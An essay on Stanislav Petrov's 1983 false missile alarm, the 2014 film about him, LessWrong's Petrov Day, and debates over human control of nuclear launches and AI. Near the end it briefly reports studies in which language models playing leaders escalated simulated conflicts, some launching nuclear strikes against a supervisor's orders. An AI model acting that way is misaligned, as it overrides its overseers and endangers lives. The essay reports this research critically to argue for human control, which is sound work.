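# The Man Who Saved the World (2014) and Stanislav Petrov as the example of a human in the loop

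## The 1983 false alarm and what Petrov decided

*The Man Who Saved the World* (2014), by the Danish director Peter Anthony, is a documentary-drama about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet lieutenant colonel who in September 1983 judged that a satellite warning of an American missile attack was false. Petrov plays himself in the later scenes, and actors re-enact the night of the alarm.

Writers on nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence often cite Petrov as the model of a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve a machine's output before it leads to action. How well he fits that model depends on where the machine's output went that night and what it could have set off.

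### Early warning and the ways of retaliating

An early-warning system is the network of satellites, radars and command posts that detects missile launches and reports them to a country's leaders, to give them time to respond. An American missile needed about 35 minutes to cross the Arctic, according to *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2010), a history of the end of the arms race that draws on interviews with Petrov. Ground radars cannot see past the curve of the Earth, so they would have detected the warheads only in the last seven to ten minutes, though *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives a figure of up to fifteen. A satellite that detects the flame of the rocket engine soon after lift-off adds ten minutes or more of warning.

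How leaders use those minutes depends on their plans for retaliation. *Launch on warning* means firing missiles as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This saves the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but a false report can start a war because ballistic missiles can't be called back. The alternative is to wait until the attack is over and fire whatever has survived. A false alarm does far less harm under that plan, since no warheads arrive and nobody has a reason to fire. Under a middle course, *launch from under attack*, the order goes out after the first warheads have exploded but while others are still falling. The Soviet Union began preparing for this in the early 1980s, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a survey by a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

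### From sunlight to alarm

The Soviet satellite system was called Oko, Russian for "eye", and the military had accepted it for service only in December 1982. Seven satellites monitored the American missile fields in turn from long elliptical orbits. At the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, each satellite viewed the fields almost edge-on, at the rim of the Earth. According to Forden and colleagues, the designers chose this angle to reduce false alarms. A climbing missile stood out against black space, where an infrared sensor picks up few other bright objects. Sunlight reflected off clouds or snow had to cross a long stretch of the lower atmosphere, which absorbs much of it at the wavelengths where rocket exhaust glows. The same air also hid a missile for its first minute or so, and the designers accepted that delay.

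On the night of the alarm, near the equinox, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was close to the top of its orbit, and a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed straight at the sun. If there were scattered clouds high over Malmstrom, above most of the air that absorbs the light, they could have acted as mirrors and reflected a concentrated glare into the sensor instead of the usual diffuse glow. As one cloud after another caught the light, the satellite would have registered a series of "launches". Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, though it is well supported. A high-level Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator, to watch the same missile fields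 from a second angle.

Cosmos 1382 sent its data to Serpukhov-15, the site south of Moscow from which the military ran Oko. A supercomputer there, the M-10, compared each bright object with the known characteristics of a rocket flare and discarded whatever did not match. It usually had fifteen or twenty objects to compare, but Hoffman reports that it had more than thirty that night. At 12:15 a.m. one of them matched. A siren went off, a panel across the top of the room lit up with the word "launch", and the display gave the report's reliability as "high", though in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) Petrov said it was "highest". The system reported four more launches within minutes, and the wording changed to "missile attack".

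The computer had only satellite data, so its "highest reliability" rating could mean only that the flash closely resembled a rocket flame. The rating did not indicate whether the United States was likely to attack.

The alarm went automatically, without waiting for Petrov, to the command post of the early-warning army, to which Serpukhov-15 belonged. Above that were the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces and then the General Staff, whose duty officer could call the country's leaders. Podvig thinks the first alarm reached the General Staff without anyone's approval. Strictly speaking, then, Petrov was not the human in the loop for the warning, and the people whose approval mattered were further up the chain of command.

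### The call

Petrov was 44 and more of an engineer than a soldier. He normally worked on the warning system's software in a nearby building, and he served as commander twice a month to stay in practice. When the siren sounded, his crew jumped up from their consoles and looked at him through the command post's glass. He told them to sit down and check the system. A full check took ten minutes, which was too long to wait if missiles were in the air.

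The crew found no fault in the equipment or the software. The satellites also carried an optical telescope as a backup, but its images were so dim that the operators had to sit in a dark room for two hours before they could see anything in them. They saw no missiles. Petrov phoned army headquarters and reported that the alarm was false. He told the Russian news agency TASS that he called after two minutes, but Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided in just under five.

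Petrov had no launch button, and his post could report an attack but not respond to one. The legend of the button comes partly from Petrov himself, who told a Russian newspaper that there had been a red one on the desk, under a metal cap with a lead seal, but that its wires had never been connected. Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, denied that there was ever any such button at Serpukhov-15, according to *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile article from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank on nuclear policy.

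Petrov reported the alarm to headquarters as a malfunction, although many retellings praise him for keeping silent. The BBC article contains both versions. Near the top, he decides not to report the launches to his superiors, and further down he calls headquarters to report a malfunction. The alarm was already on its way up the chain of command, and his call added a human judgment that the machine was wrong. Silence would have left the alarm uncontradicted.

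It is unclear how far he broke the rules in doing so. Petrov said the protocol required the duty officer to base his decision on the computer readouts and treated the telescope operators as only a support service. According to the PIR Center article, judging the alarm was not his job, and he should have passed it up to the main warning centre for comparison with other sensors. On either account, he went beyond his instructions by vouching for his own conclusion. The reprimand he received a few days later was for mistakes in the logbook.

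Over the years Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he could not see why anyone would start a war with five. He also distrusted the warning system because he knew its flaws. Of the first thirteen satellites that the Soviet Union launched to test it, only seven had worked for more than a hundred days, and his superiors had told the team to overlook the shortcomings for the time being. The strength of the alert also bothered him, because a signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that a real one could have done so under those conditions.

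The lack of confirmation from ground radar, which most accounts mention, is a poor reason for Petrov's call. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, lists it among the grounds for his suspicion. But missiles with a 35-minute flight would have come into radar view about twenty minutes after launch at the earliest, and Petrov had phoned long before then. An empty radar screen could only reassure him afterwards. This fits what he told the BBC, that he felt relief 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

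The telescope report is a better reason because it arrived in time, but Petrov's accounts of it vary. He said in some interviews that the lack of visual confirmation helped him decide, and in others that his instructions forbade him to use it.

Petrov told Hoffman, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." In 2013 he put the odds that the alarm was false at 50-50 and said he had never been absolutely sure.

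### What an alarm is worth

An example with invented numbers helps show how worried an officer in Petrov's position should have been, because intuition tends to be wrong in such cases.

Suppose that on any given night the chance of an American attack is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the satellites detect a real attack 99 times out of 100, and that on a night without an attack they raise a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. Now take ten million such nights. An attack comes on 1,000 of them, and the satellites catch 990. On the remaining 9,999,000 nights nothing happens, and the satellites raise the alarm anyway on 9,999. That makes 10,989 alarms, of which 990 are real, or 9 per cent. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

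P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

Although the detector is very good, ten out of eleven of its alarms are false because attacks are much rarer than faults.

The number of missiles reported is also evidence. If half of all faults produce a report of just five missiles, but only one real attack in a hundred does, then about 10 of the 990 true alarms would show five missiles, compared with about 5,000 of the 9,999 false ones. The chance that a five-missile alarm is real would then be about 0.2 per cent, so an officer would have good reason to report a malfunction.

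In a crisis the same reasoning gives a much less comfortable answer. Raise the starting chance of attack to 1 in 100 and leave everything else alone. An alarm now means a 91 per cent chance of attack, and the five-missile clue brings that down only to 17 per cent, about one in six. (On these numbers, Petrov's 50-50 would correspond to a starting chance of roughly 1 in 20.)

Petrov's argument about the five missiles depended on his belief that no attack was coming, and there were reasons to doubt that belief in the autumn of 1983. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was preparing to station new missiles in Europe. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and feared a surprise strike on Moscow. Hoffman describes Petrov as privately contemptuous of the party bosses and unmoved by their talk of the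 American enemy, which probably kept his own estimate of the risk low. A colleague who took that talk seriously could have looked at the same five missiles and confirmed the alarm without making any error of logic. Petrov thought this would have happened if someone else had been on duty. He said that the others on his team were professional soldiers and that it was lucky he had the shift.

### Whether a confirmed alarm would have led to war

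Podvig considers a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely", whatever Petrov had said on the phone. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, all senior to Serpukhov-15, would have assessed the alarm. If all three had believed it, the General Staff would have set up a conference call that almost certainly had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. At that stage, these men would have issued at most a "preliminary command". Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime, and the preliminary command switched on the channels for transmitting one. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after those explosions, and could still decide against it.

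This procedure rested on a decision from around 1970, when a government commission considered launch on warning and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack. Geography was one reason. The Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward, so leaders who waited for a second kind of sensor to confirm a satellite warning would have had almost no time left to decide.

Earlier mishaps support the view that the upper levels could recognise a false alarm. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, showing off the equipment to a visiting party official, ran a training programme that simulated a missile attack from China, without telling anyone. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff, and the army command centre called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert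 to about thirty command centres of the missile forces, and only one obeyed. These cases are better evidence than any doctrine because they show how officers responded to a false alarm and a false order, though neither happened in a year as tense as 1983.

Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command who had served in the Strategic Air Command, saw the Soviet system differently. Blair (2014) wrote in *Mad Fiction* that the Soviets had followed the United States into an "accident-prone policy of launch-on-warning" because a few well-aimed weapons could have killed the leaders on either side or cut them off from their forces. Neither side could safely wait for the first explosions. Blair described the whole Soviet system on Petrov's night as on hair-trigger alert and prone to mistakes. Leaders with a report of an attack under way and a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen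 to retaliate. Blair's often-quoted figure of ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide, which appears in PBS's *Russian Roulette*, refers to Russia in the 1990s.

Podvig has the stronger case on the written procedure. He relies on people who worked inside the Soviet system, among them the defence-industry official Gennady Khromov, whereas Blair asserts the Soviet policy in a single sentence of a book review, without a source. But frightened people may not follow a written procedure. Blair quotes Lee Butler, a former commander of the American strategic forces, on how far practice could depart from policy in the United States. Official policy there assumed that the country would absorb the first wave, but the planners built a system that pushed the president towards launching before it arrived. Something similar could have been true in Moscow. Podvig grants that the Soviet equipment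 would have allowed a launch on warning, and argues only that it would have been extremely risky.

Even if Blair is right about the posture, five missiles may not have been enough to trigger a launch. Forden and colleagues report that Russian experts have said their doctrine for launching under attack required detecting a massive strike, though some Western analysts believe the threshold was lower.

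When Petrov received an award at the United Nations in New York in January 2006, Russia's mission to the UN said in a press release that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. It said neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would even have considered using nuclear weapons without confirmation from several sources, such as radars, satellites and intelligence reports. The mission had an obvious interest in making Soviet command look safe. Its claim agrees with Podvig's view that a satellite alarm alone would not have been enough, but it omits the rule about waiting for explosions, which is the more important safeguard in his account. The claim also covers only the Soviet period. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against the country among the conditions for nuclear use.

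Much about the incident is likely to stay unresolved, because hardly any documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are public. Outsiders know about that night mainly from Petrov's interviews, which do not always agree, and from the recollections of his superior Yuri Votintsev, who first made the incident public in the 1990s. Even the date is uncertain. Most accounts put the alarm in the first hours of 26 September, but Hoffman has the shift begin on the evening of the 26th, which would put the alarm on the 27th, and one semi-official Russian history places it in July. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act on the alarm, but no record has surfaced of how its officers interpreted it in the minutes before Petrov's verdict reached them.

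## How the 2014 film tells the story

Peter Anthony's film retells the events of 1983 and is also a source for them, because Anthony based the script on his own interviews with Petrov. He and his producer, Jakob Staberg, first visited Petrov in 2004 and filmed him over six years. The film is about nuclear warning and what became of Petrov, not artificial intelligence.

### An old man's journey and a night in 1983

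In the documentary strand, Petrov is a bad-tempered widower who travels the United States with a Russian interpreter, Galina Kalinina. He accepts an award at the United Nations in New York and visits the silo of a Minuteman II, the kind of missile he used to watch for by satellite. The review *The Man Who Saved the World* (Gormley, 2015) quotes him comparing the missile's "tight waist" to a beautiful woman's. He meets Matt Damon, whom he mistakes for Robert De Niro's son, and then Kevin Costner, his favourite actor, on a film set.

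The other strand is acted, with Sergey Shnyryov playing the younger Petrov on the night of the alarm and in the bad years after it. Another review, *The Man Who Saved the World (2014)* (Taylor, 2015), gives the fullest account of the plot. Petrov gets a severe reprimand, partly for not filling in the daily report. He later leaves the forces to nurse his wife, Raya, who is dying of cancer, and ends up alone and drinking.

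Petrov's estrangement from his mother connects the strands. She preferred his younger brother and went to live with him, and Petrov stopped speaking to her. He shouts at Kalinina when she first mentions his mother. Later, in America, Kalinina tells him bluntly that he wants countries to forgive each other when he can't even talk to his own mother, and she makes sure they reconcile. Anthony wanted the audience to draw the same parallel. He told The Hollywood News that the message was to forget the past and reach out to enemies, and that this message had seemed naive to him when he first cut the film.

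This plot makes the alarm the cause of Petrov's ruined life as well as the moment he saved the world. His career after 1983 was less bleak than that suggests. According to The Moscow Times, he retired from the military in 1984 and then worked as a senior engineer for the institute behind the warning system. But he was poor and isolated by the time Anthony met him. Beyond Nuclear International's *Stanislav Petrov asked for nothing. We owe him everything* (2018) reports that Anthony found him boiling his leather belt to make soup.

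### How Anthony got the story

Anthony and Staberg had planned a one-hour film of interviews, on a budget of a little under two million Danish kroner. In Gruvi's *Making "The Man Who Saved the World"*, Staberg explains that the finished film cost six times as much. The plan began to grow on the first visit, when Petrov showed them hundreds of fan letters. One was from an organisation that wanted to give him an award. Another was from Costner, and Anthony remembers that it came with a cheque for about six hundred dollars. Petrov spoke no English and had not replied to Costner. The filmmakers helped him write back and contacted the organisation.

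So the filmmakers helped to bring about the journey they filmed. They also seem to have simplified it. Reviewers describe a single trip with one interpreter, but Staberg says that they returned to the United States because more people wanted to meet Petrov, and that they worked with several translators. The award came from the Association of World Citizens, as the PIR Center article notes, but some of the publicity, such as Film School Radio's programme note, attributed it to the United Nations.

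Getting Petrov to talk was harder. "I'm a Russian Colonel, we don't talk about that," he told Anthony when asked about his personal life. He described how dangerous the night had been when the camera was off, but once it was running he played the incident down as a little mistake that wasn't Russia's fault. Anthony believed this version was a lie, which Petrov told out of an old fear of giving away military secrets. He decided to try to "break him", and the crew kept asking the same questions until Petrov forgot himself and began yelling. Anthony told The Hollywood News that this was "very evil" and that you are not supposed to do it. He told the *Daily Telegraph*, as quoted by Beyond Nuclear International, that he only got the true story when Petrov was angry.

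Asking the same question over and over is a risky way to gather evidence, because the person learns that his answer was not the one wanted and may change it to make the questioning stop. Anthony had also already decided which version was true, and the calm answer he rejected is in some ways closer to Podvig's view of the danger. In Anthony's favour, Petrov had talked about the danger off camera before the pressure began, and a retired Soviet officer had good reason to be careful in front of a foreign film crew. The outbursts are probably good evidence of how Petrov felt about his treatment, but weaker evidence of what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm.

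Anthony and Staberg first edited the footage of the real Petrov and found that it explained his present life but not why anyone would call him the man who saved the world. Anthony then wrote the acted scenes in the command post and with Petrov's wife. Translators put the script into Russian so that Petrov could read it, and his comments were translated into English for the next draft.

The filmmakers built a full-scale copy of the command centre in Riga. Anthony, who had trained as an architect, worked out the room's design with Petrov. He said the original had burned down and the Russians would never have let him film there. About 200 people worked on the set, and they shot some 45 minutes of film in three weeks. When Petrov saw the room, he shed a tear and said it was a little prettier than it used to be.

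This checking kept the script close to Petrov's memory but could not correct any errors in it. When Anthony and Staberg describe how they wrote the script, neither mentions a second witness from the night shift.

### The night on screen and in the record

The re-enactment stays in one room with one officer, who has a few minutes to decide. This fairly shows what Petrov could see from his desk, but it represents the Soviet warning system poorly because it leaves out the command posts elsewhere that would have judged the alarm after him.

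Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his word on the alarm was not final, but reviews suggest that some viewers came away with a different impression. *Film Review* (Ebiri, 2015), in *Spirituality & Health*, says it was up to Petrov to confirm the launch and "open the floodgates to a Soviet nuclear response". CineVue's *Film Review* credits him with a decision against using nuclear weapons, and The Moscow Times writes that he refused to order their launch. Flick Filosopher's *The Man Who Saved the World documentary review* says a different choice "would have meant global nuclear war".

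The staging may not be the only cause of these mistakes, since they also appear in the film's publicity. The synopsis on Labocine's *The Man Who Saved The World* page calls Petrov "commander-in-chief" and says he has to decide whether Russia should fire. In *DFI-FILM Cannes Issue 2013*, the Danish Film Institute headlined its notice "The Man Who Didn't Push the Button". People who came to the film from nuclear policy were more careful. *The Man Who Saved the World*, a blog post from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, welcomed the film and correctly described Petrov's job as alerting Soviet leaders to an attack.

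According to the PIR Center article, the film shows Petrov waiting until the last moment to pass on the information, while he looks to the soldiers at the monitors to confirm it. Taylor also describes him as hesitating to inform his superiors. This suspense comes from a choice Petrov did not have, because the alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically. He could contradict it, but he could not withhold it.

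There is more evidence for the monitors themselves, though Petrov gave differing accounts in interviews of whether he relied on what their operators saw. Anthony had to choose one version to film the scene, and viewers can't tell from the film that there was another.

*'The Man Who Saved the World' trivializes the subject matter*, the Los Angeles Times review of the film, says that Petrov "waited for radar confirmation". Petrov can't have done so, because he phoned too early for radar to have confirmed anything.

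Time Out's article *The Man Who Saved the World* opens with a red button on Petrov's desk that starts flashing and sets off a deafening alarm. The only button Petrov described was dead, and in Hoffman's history the warning comes from a siren and a lit panel.

The film's scenes of the aftermath are better supported. Petrov said elsewhere that he was reprimanded over paperwork and that he left the military to look after his wife. The PIR Center article treats his departure as one of the points on which his story kept changing, because he blamed it at various times on his wife's illness, the logbook and a commission in search of a scapegoat. These explanations are compatible, though, since an officer can get a reprimand he thinks unfair and then leave because his wife is ill.

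The article's own explanation is that the army discharged Petrov for disclosing the incident without permission. It gives no source, and the claim is doubtful because Petrov left in 1984 and the article itself says the incident was first mentioned publicly in 1993. The contradictions about the button and the monitors are harder to explain. The article concludes from them that Petrov was embellishing. Some embellishment is likely after years of interviews, but he could also have contradicted himself unintentionally when recalling a few frightening minutes decades later.

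The PIR Center says the film is perhaps true only in the episodes where Petrov receives his awards, and calls the rest "a loose adaptation of events". That description is reasonable for the minutes before the phone call, but too harsh for the rest of the film, since sources outside it support the false alarm, the five missiles and the reprimand.

Anthony defended his method by saying that telling a true story mattered more than keeping to a format. This addresses the objection to using actors in a documentary, but not the PIR Center's complaint that the story itself is wrong.

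### Release and reception

Sources date the film anywhere from 2004 to 2015. The PIR Center gives 2004, the year work on it began. Chino Kino's *Hot Docs announces programming for 2013 festival* (2013), which reproduces a press release from the Toronto documentary festival, lists the film in that spring's programme. The Danish Film Institute was advertising a 103-minute version at about the same time. Film Platform's *The Man Who Saved the World* records a nomination at Hot Docs.

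Gormley, however, says the film premiered at the Woodstock Film Festival in New York State in October 2014, and Staberg also dates the release to late 2014. The most likely explanation is that Hot Docs selected an earlier cut. The Danish Film Institute's entry for the film lists the year as 2014 and the length as 105 minutes.

In February 2015, the producers arranged showings at more than thirty American colleges to revive concern about nuclear weapons, according to Fordham University, which hosted one. The general release followed later that year. British listings differ on whether the film opened in March or May. It opened in Danish cinemas on 11 June and in New York on 18 September.

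Award bodies differed on whether the film was fiction or documentary. The Woodstock Film Festival gave it honourable mentions for editing and in the audience award, both in the fiction categories. In 2016 it won best documentary at Denmark's two main film awards, the Robert, from the Danish Film Academy, and the Bodil, from the country's critics.

Critics disagreed over the same question. Taylor called the film a "masterful debut" whose strands fit together seamlessly, and Gormley thought no other form could have told the story. Daniel Gold of the *New York Times*, quoted by Film School Radio, wrote that it deserved a wide audience. Others doubted the film's authenticity. The Los Angeles Times called it a "disingenuous" re-enactment at best and a reality show at worst. Its reviewer noted that the camera keeps filming long after Petrov has told everyone to get lost, and wondered why an interpreter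 who could barely tolerate Petrov would escort him across America. The HeyUGuys reviewer found the present-day footage "oddly fabricated". CineVue gave the film three stars out of five and said the clash of styles made it hard to judge whether the narration was reliable.

These critics were most suspicious of the scenes with the real Petrov, including the award ceremonies that the PIR Center was willing to believe. Staberg's account gives them some grounds. He speaks of Petrov as "kind of starring himself" and describes a travelling crew with two cameramen, a sound recordist and about 300 kilograms of equipment. This doesn't prove that Anthony scripted any particular quarrel, or the reconciliation. But people don't behave quite naturally in front of a crew like that, and Petrov had already given different answers on camera than off it.

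In the Village Voice's *We All Almost Died in a Nuclear Accident in 1983*, the reviewer wrote that heavy-handed editing often reduced the real Petrov to a comic grouch, and that Shnyryov's performance in some ways served him better. Shnyryov told Anthony that he was a little ashamed that no Russian director had made the film.

Petrov had read the script and seen many of the takes, but he had not watched the finished film when Anthony spoke to The Hollywood News. He had fallen ill on the day of a planned screening in Vienna. Anthony wanted him to see it with an audience because he feared how Petrov would react to the yelling and swearing if he watched it alone. The film premiered in Moscow on 22 February 2018, nine months after Petrov's death.

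## How the story is used in arguments about nuclear command and AI

A member of LessWrong, the main internet forum of the rationalist community, posted a notice about Anthony's film eight days before it opened in New York. The community's members discuss how to reason well and worry a good deal about advanced AI. Many of them already knew of Petrov because the forum has a holiday in his honour.

### Petrov Day

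Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, started the holiday Petrov Day with a post on 26 September 2007, according to LessWrong's index page of the same name. In the post, he asked readers to "take a minute to not destroy the world".

Since 2014 some people have marked Petrov Day with a candlelit ceremony at home. The ceremony is meant to make catastrophic risk "emotionally salient" to people who already take it seriously, according to LessWrong's illustrated guide *Petrov Day*. The guests read aloud a history of humanity and light candles that stand for inventions, from fire to computers. During the reading they write down the name of their oldest known relative and something they learned that week, and put the papers in a pile. When they reach the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one guest holds a candle over the pile and lets the wax drip. After the next passage, about a Soviet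 submarine officer named Vasili Arkhipov who refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo, the candle goes back in its holder and the papers stay unburnt.

LessWrong (2025) published the illustrated version on that year's anniversary. *A new version of the Petrov Day booklet* (2026) combines four earlier scripts and adds events from 2026, including the expiry of New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. It leaves out most of the passages on AI research so that friends with no interest in AI risk can take part.

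LessWrong has held its own observance of Petrov Day since 2019. In the original version, the organisers gave chosen users the power to take down the site's front page for 24 hours and hoped that nobody would use it. In 2020, the organisers emailed launch codes to 270 users just after midnight, according to *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (2020). Each user had a different code, so everyone would know who had used one.

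The page went down that year after Chris Leong, one of the 270, entered his codes. An account posing as the organisers had sent him a message saying that selected users had to enter their codes to keep the site up. The organisers had not planned this, but the trick recreated the central problem of 1983, when someone had to decide whether to believe an official-looking message that was false.

In 2021 the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, joined the exercise. Trusted users of each site could take down the other one. *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021) reports that some people loved the exercise and others sharply criticised it. In it, an organiser apologised to anyone the exercise had upset.

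Members also disagreed about the lesson of Petrov's story. The early exercises presented him as a model of restraint who did not destroy the world when he could have. Critics replied that he was an odd example to use for a rule against acting alone, since he had put his own judgement above his instructions. Others found it ironic that a ritual honouring a man who resisted social pressure relied on fear of public shame to keep people from pressing a button. One critic compared the organisers to a recovering addict who carries drugs around to make a point about resisting temptation.

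The critics had a good case, partly because Petrov had no working button. His job was to judge whether a warning was true, and the early exercises gave users no warning to judge. Later exercises were closer to his situation. In 2023 the organisers dropped the big red button because some of the biggest moral dilemmas do not come clearly labelled, according to *Petrov Day Retrospective, 2023* (2023). The 2024 game had generals, who could launch an attack, and Petrovs, who reported whether they believed one was coming. *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (2024) says the designers gave the generals real incentives to attack. Otherwise a Petrov could have reported a false alarm every time without looking at the evidence. The designers also lowered the stakes by limiting any losses to the 300 or so people who had opted in.

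In 2018, the year after Petrov died, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI and nuclear weapons, gave him its $50,000 Future of Life Award. His daughter accepted it in New York. The previous year's award had gone to Arkhipov's family.

### Three different rules

People cite Petrov in support of three rules that are easy to confuse:

- **A person must approve any nuclear launch.** Christopher Heatherly, a retired American lieutenant colonel, draws a broad version of this rule from the story in Small Wars Journal's *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (2025), where he applies it to all lethal force.
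- **Operators should doubt a machine's warnings.** Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, describe the worry that the next person in Petrov's position may simply trust the computer.
- **Anyone in a post must be able to refuse an order or a procedure.** This is the view of the Petrov Day participants who admire him most for resisting pressure.

A country can follow one of these rules and break the others. A president who approves whatever the warning computer recommends keeps a person in charge of the launch but does not question the warning. An officer may doubt a warning but still confirm it because he expects to be punished otherwise. Heatherly similarly warns that if superiors do not back commanders who reject AI advice, people will end up "rubberstamping" the machine's decisions.

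Arkhipov is a better example than Petrov of a person whose approval was necessary. In the ceremony's account, firing required the consent of all three senior officers on the submarine, and he alone refused. But no machine had misled the crew, who mistook American depth charges, meant to force them to the surface, for the start of a war.

### The argument for keeping a person in charge

As an argument for human approval of launches, the Petrov story has three premises and a conclusion:

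1. The machine reported an attack that was not happening.
2. A person noticed the error and prevented a war.
3. A machine in that person's place would not have noticed.
4. Therefore a person must always have the final say over nuclear weapons.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside briefly recount Petrov's story in a passage on automated retaliation. They conclude that the false alarm could have started a nuclear war if an AI had been in control.

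Nobody disputes that the machine was wrong. The second premise is weaker, and writers often make it look stronger by getting the facts wrong. The alarm had already gone past Petrov, and officers above him would have judged it too. But Heatherly writes that Petrov decided not to inform his superiors, and Schwartz and Horowitz write that he chose not to report the warning up the chain of command. That would have made him the only barrier between the computer and the country's leaders.

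Heatherly proposes "Petrov's Law", a rule modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. Under this rule, people would make every final decision to kill or spare someone, because he believes only they can "rationalize, empathize, and understand the consequences". He would still let AI do much of the supporting work. He distinguishes control, which follows rules and procedures, from command, which requires judgement when information is missing. To teach the difference, he asked officer cadets to solve simple maths problems and then draw the Mona Lisa. He argues that AI is good at control, but that no current system can match a human commander.

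To show why Petrov's Law is needed, Heatherly imagines the night of the alarm with an AI in Petrov's place. The AI treats the false alarm as real and reports it to the General Staff, whose officers are too far from the system's daily work to spot the error. They order a launch that destroys the world. The launch complies with Petrov's Law because people made the final decision, so the scenario is a better argument for keeping people who understand the sensors at the warning stage than for the law itself.

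The third premise, that a machine would not have noticed, depends on the machine. A programmer could easily encode Petrov's best-known reason, that nobody starts a war with five missiles, as a minimum number of missiles, but his distrust of the satellites would have been harder to write down in advance.

A machine could also have assessed the alarm less accurately than Petrov did if it had started from a less accurate estimate of American intentions. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets fed it selective data that confirmed their fears. Its biased output contributed to another scare in 1983, when they raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. A computer that started from VRYAN's estimate would have been much more likely than Petrov to treat a report of five missiles as real.

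*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national decision-makers with nuclear weapons in simulated conflicts. All five escalated the conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. These results are a good reason not to let such models decide on a launch, though the models are now old. They are weaker evidence for the third premise, because the models were not checking whether a warning was true.

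### Putin's version

Vladimir Putin, who as Russian president can order a nuclear launch, also told Petrov's story on 1 October 2026, at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, a foreign-policy forum. He said that any algorithm would have classified the signal as clear grounds for a strike, but an experienced officer suspected a fault and was right. The Russian term he used for the strike, as quoted in Stanislav Mamrov's *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова* (2026), means launch on warning.

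Putin granted that people cannot analyse a situation as fast as a machine, but said that they have intuition and can make unexpected decisions that turn out to be the only right ones. He also expected algorithms to take on more responsibility, including in military uses, according to Life.ru's *Человек против алгоритма* (2026). Lenta.ru's *Путин вспомнил о спасшем мир от ядерной войны советском офицере* (2026) ended its account of the speech by mentioning Anthony's film.

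The speech is hard to reconcile with Russia's position in 2006, when its mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. If that was true, an algorithm at Serpukhov-15 would only have sent the General Staff a false alarm, which they would have checked against other sources. Putin could have meant an algorithm in charge of the whole chain, from the satellite to the launch order, but Petrov's post was only one part of it.

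The two statements probably differ because they had different purposes. In 2006 the mission was defending Soviet command after an award for Petrov made it look reckless. In 2026 Putin needed an example of something people do better than machines.

His description also fits the doctrine Russia has published since 2020 better than the Soviet policy of 1983, at least as Podvig describes it.

In the same speech, Putin said it was essential that weapons of mass destruction never be used (The Moscow Times, *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk*, 2026). His praise of Petrov does not commit him to keeping a person in charge of Russia's weapons.

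### The case for automation

Petrov had to decide because a warning system had failed, and a better system might have spared him the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise other researchers' case for this view. AI can process far more data in a few minutes than a person can, so it may raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer real attacks. Earlier and more accurate warnings would also give leaders more time to think.

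An operator should also doubt a better system less. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the satellites raised a false alarm on 1 quiet night in 1,000, and only 9 per cent of alarms were real. If improvements cut the false alarm rate to 1 quiet night in 100,000 and nothing else changed, about 91 per cent of alarms would be real. An operator who kept dismissing alarms as Petrov did would then usually be wrong.

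It is unclear whether AI could make a judgment like Petrov's. There has never been a nuclear missile attack of the kind early-warning systems are built to detect, so developers have no real examples to train on. They would have to use simulations, which can leave out whatever the designers failed to foresee, such as sunlight reflecting off high clouds at the wrong angle.

A few writers want to automate retaliation as well as warning. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated system. Their precedent was the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed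 the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, which still left the last step to a person.

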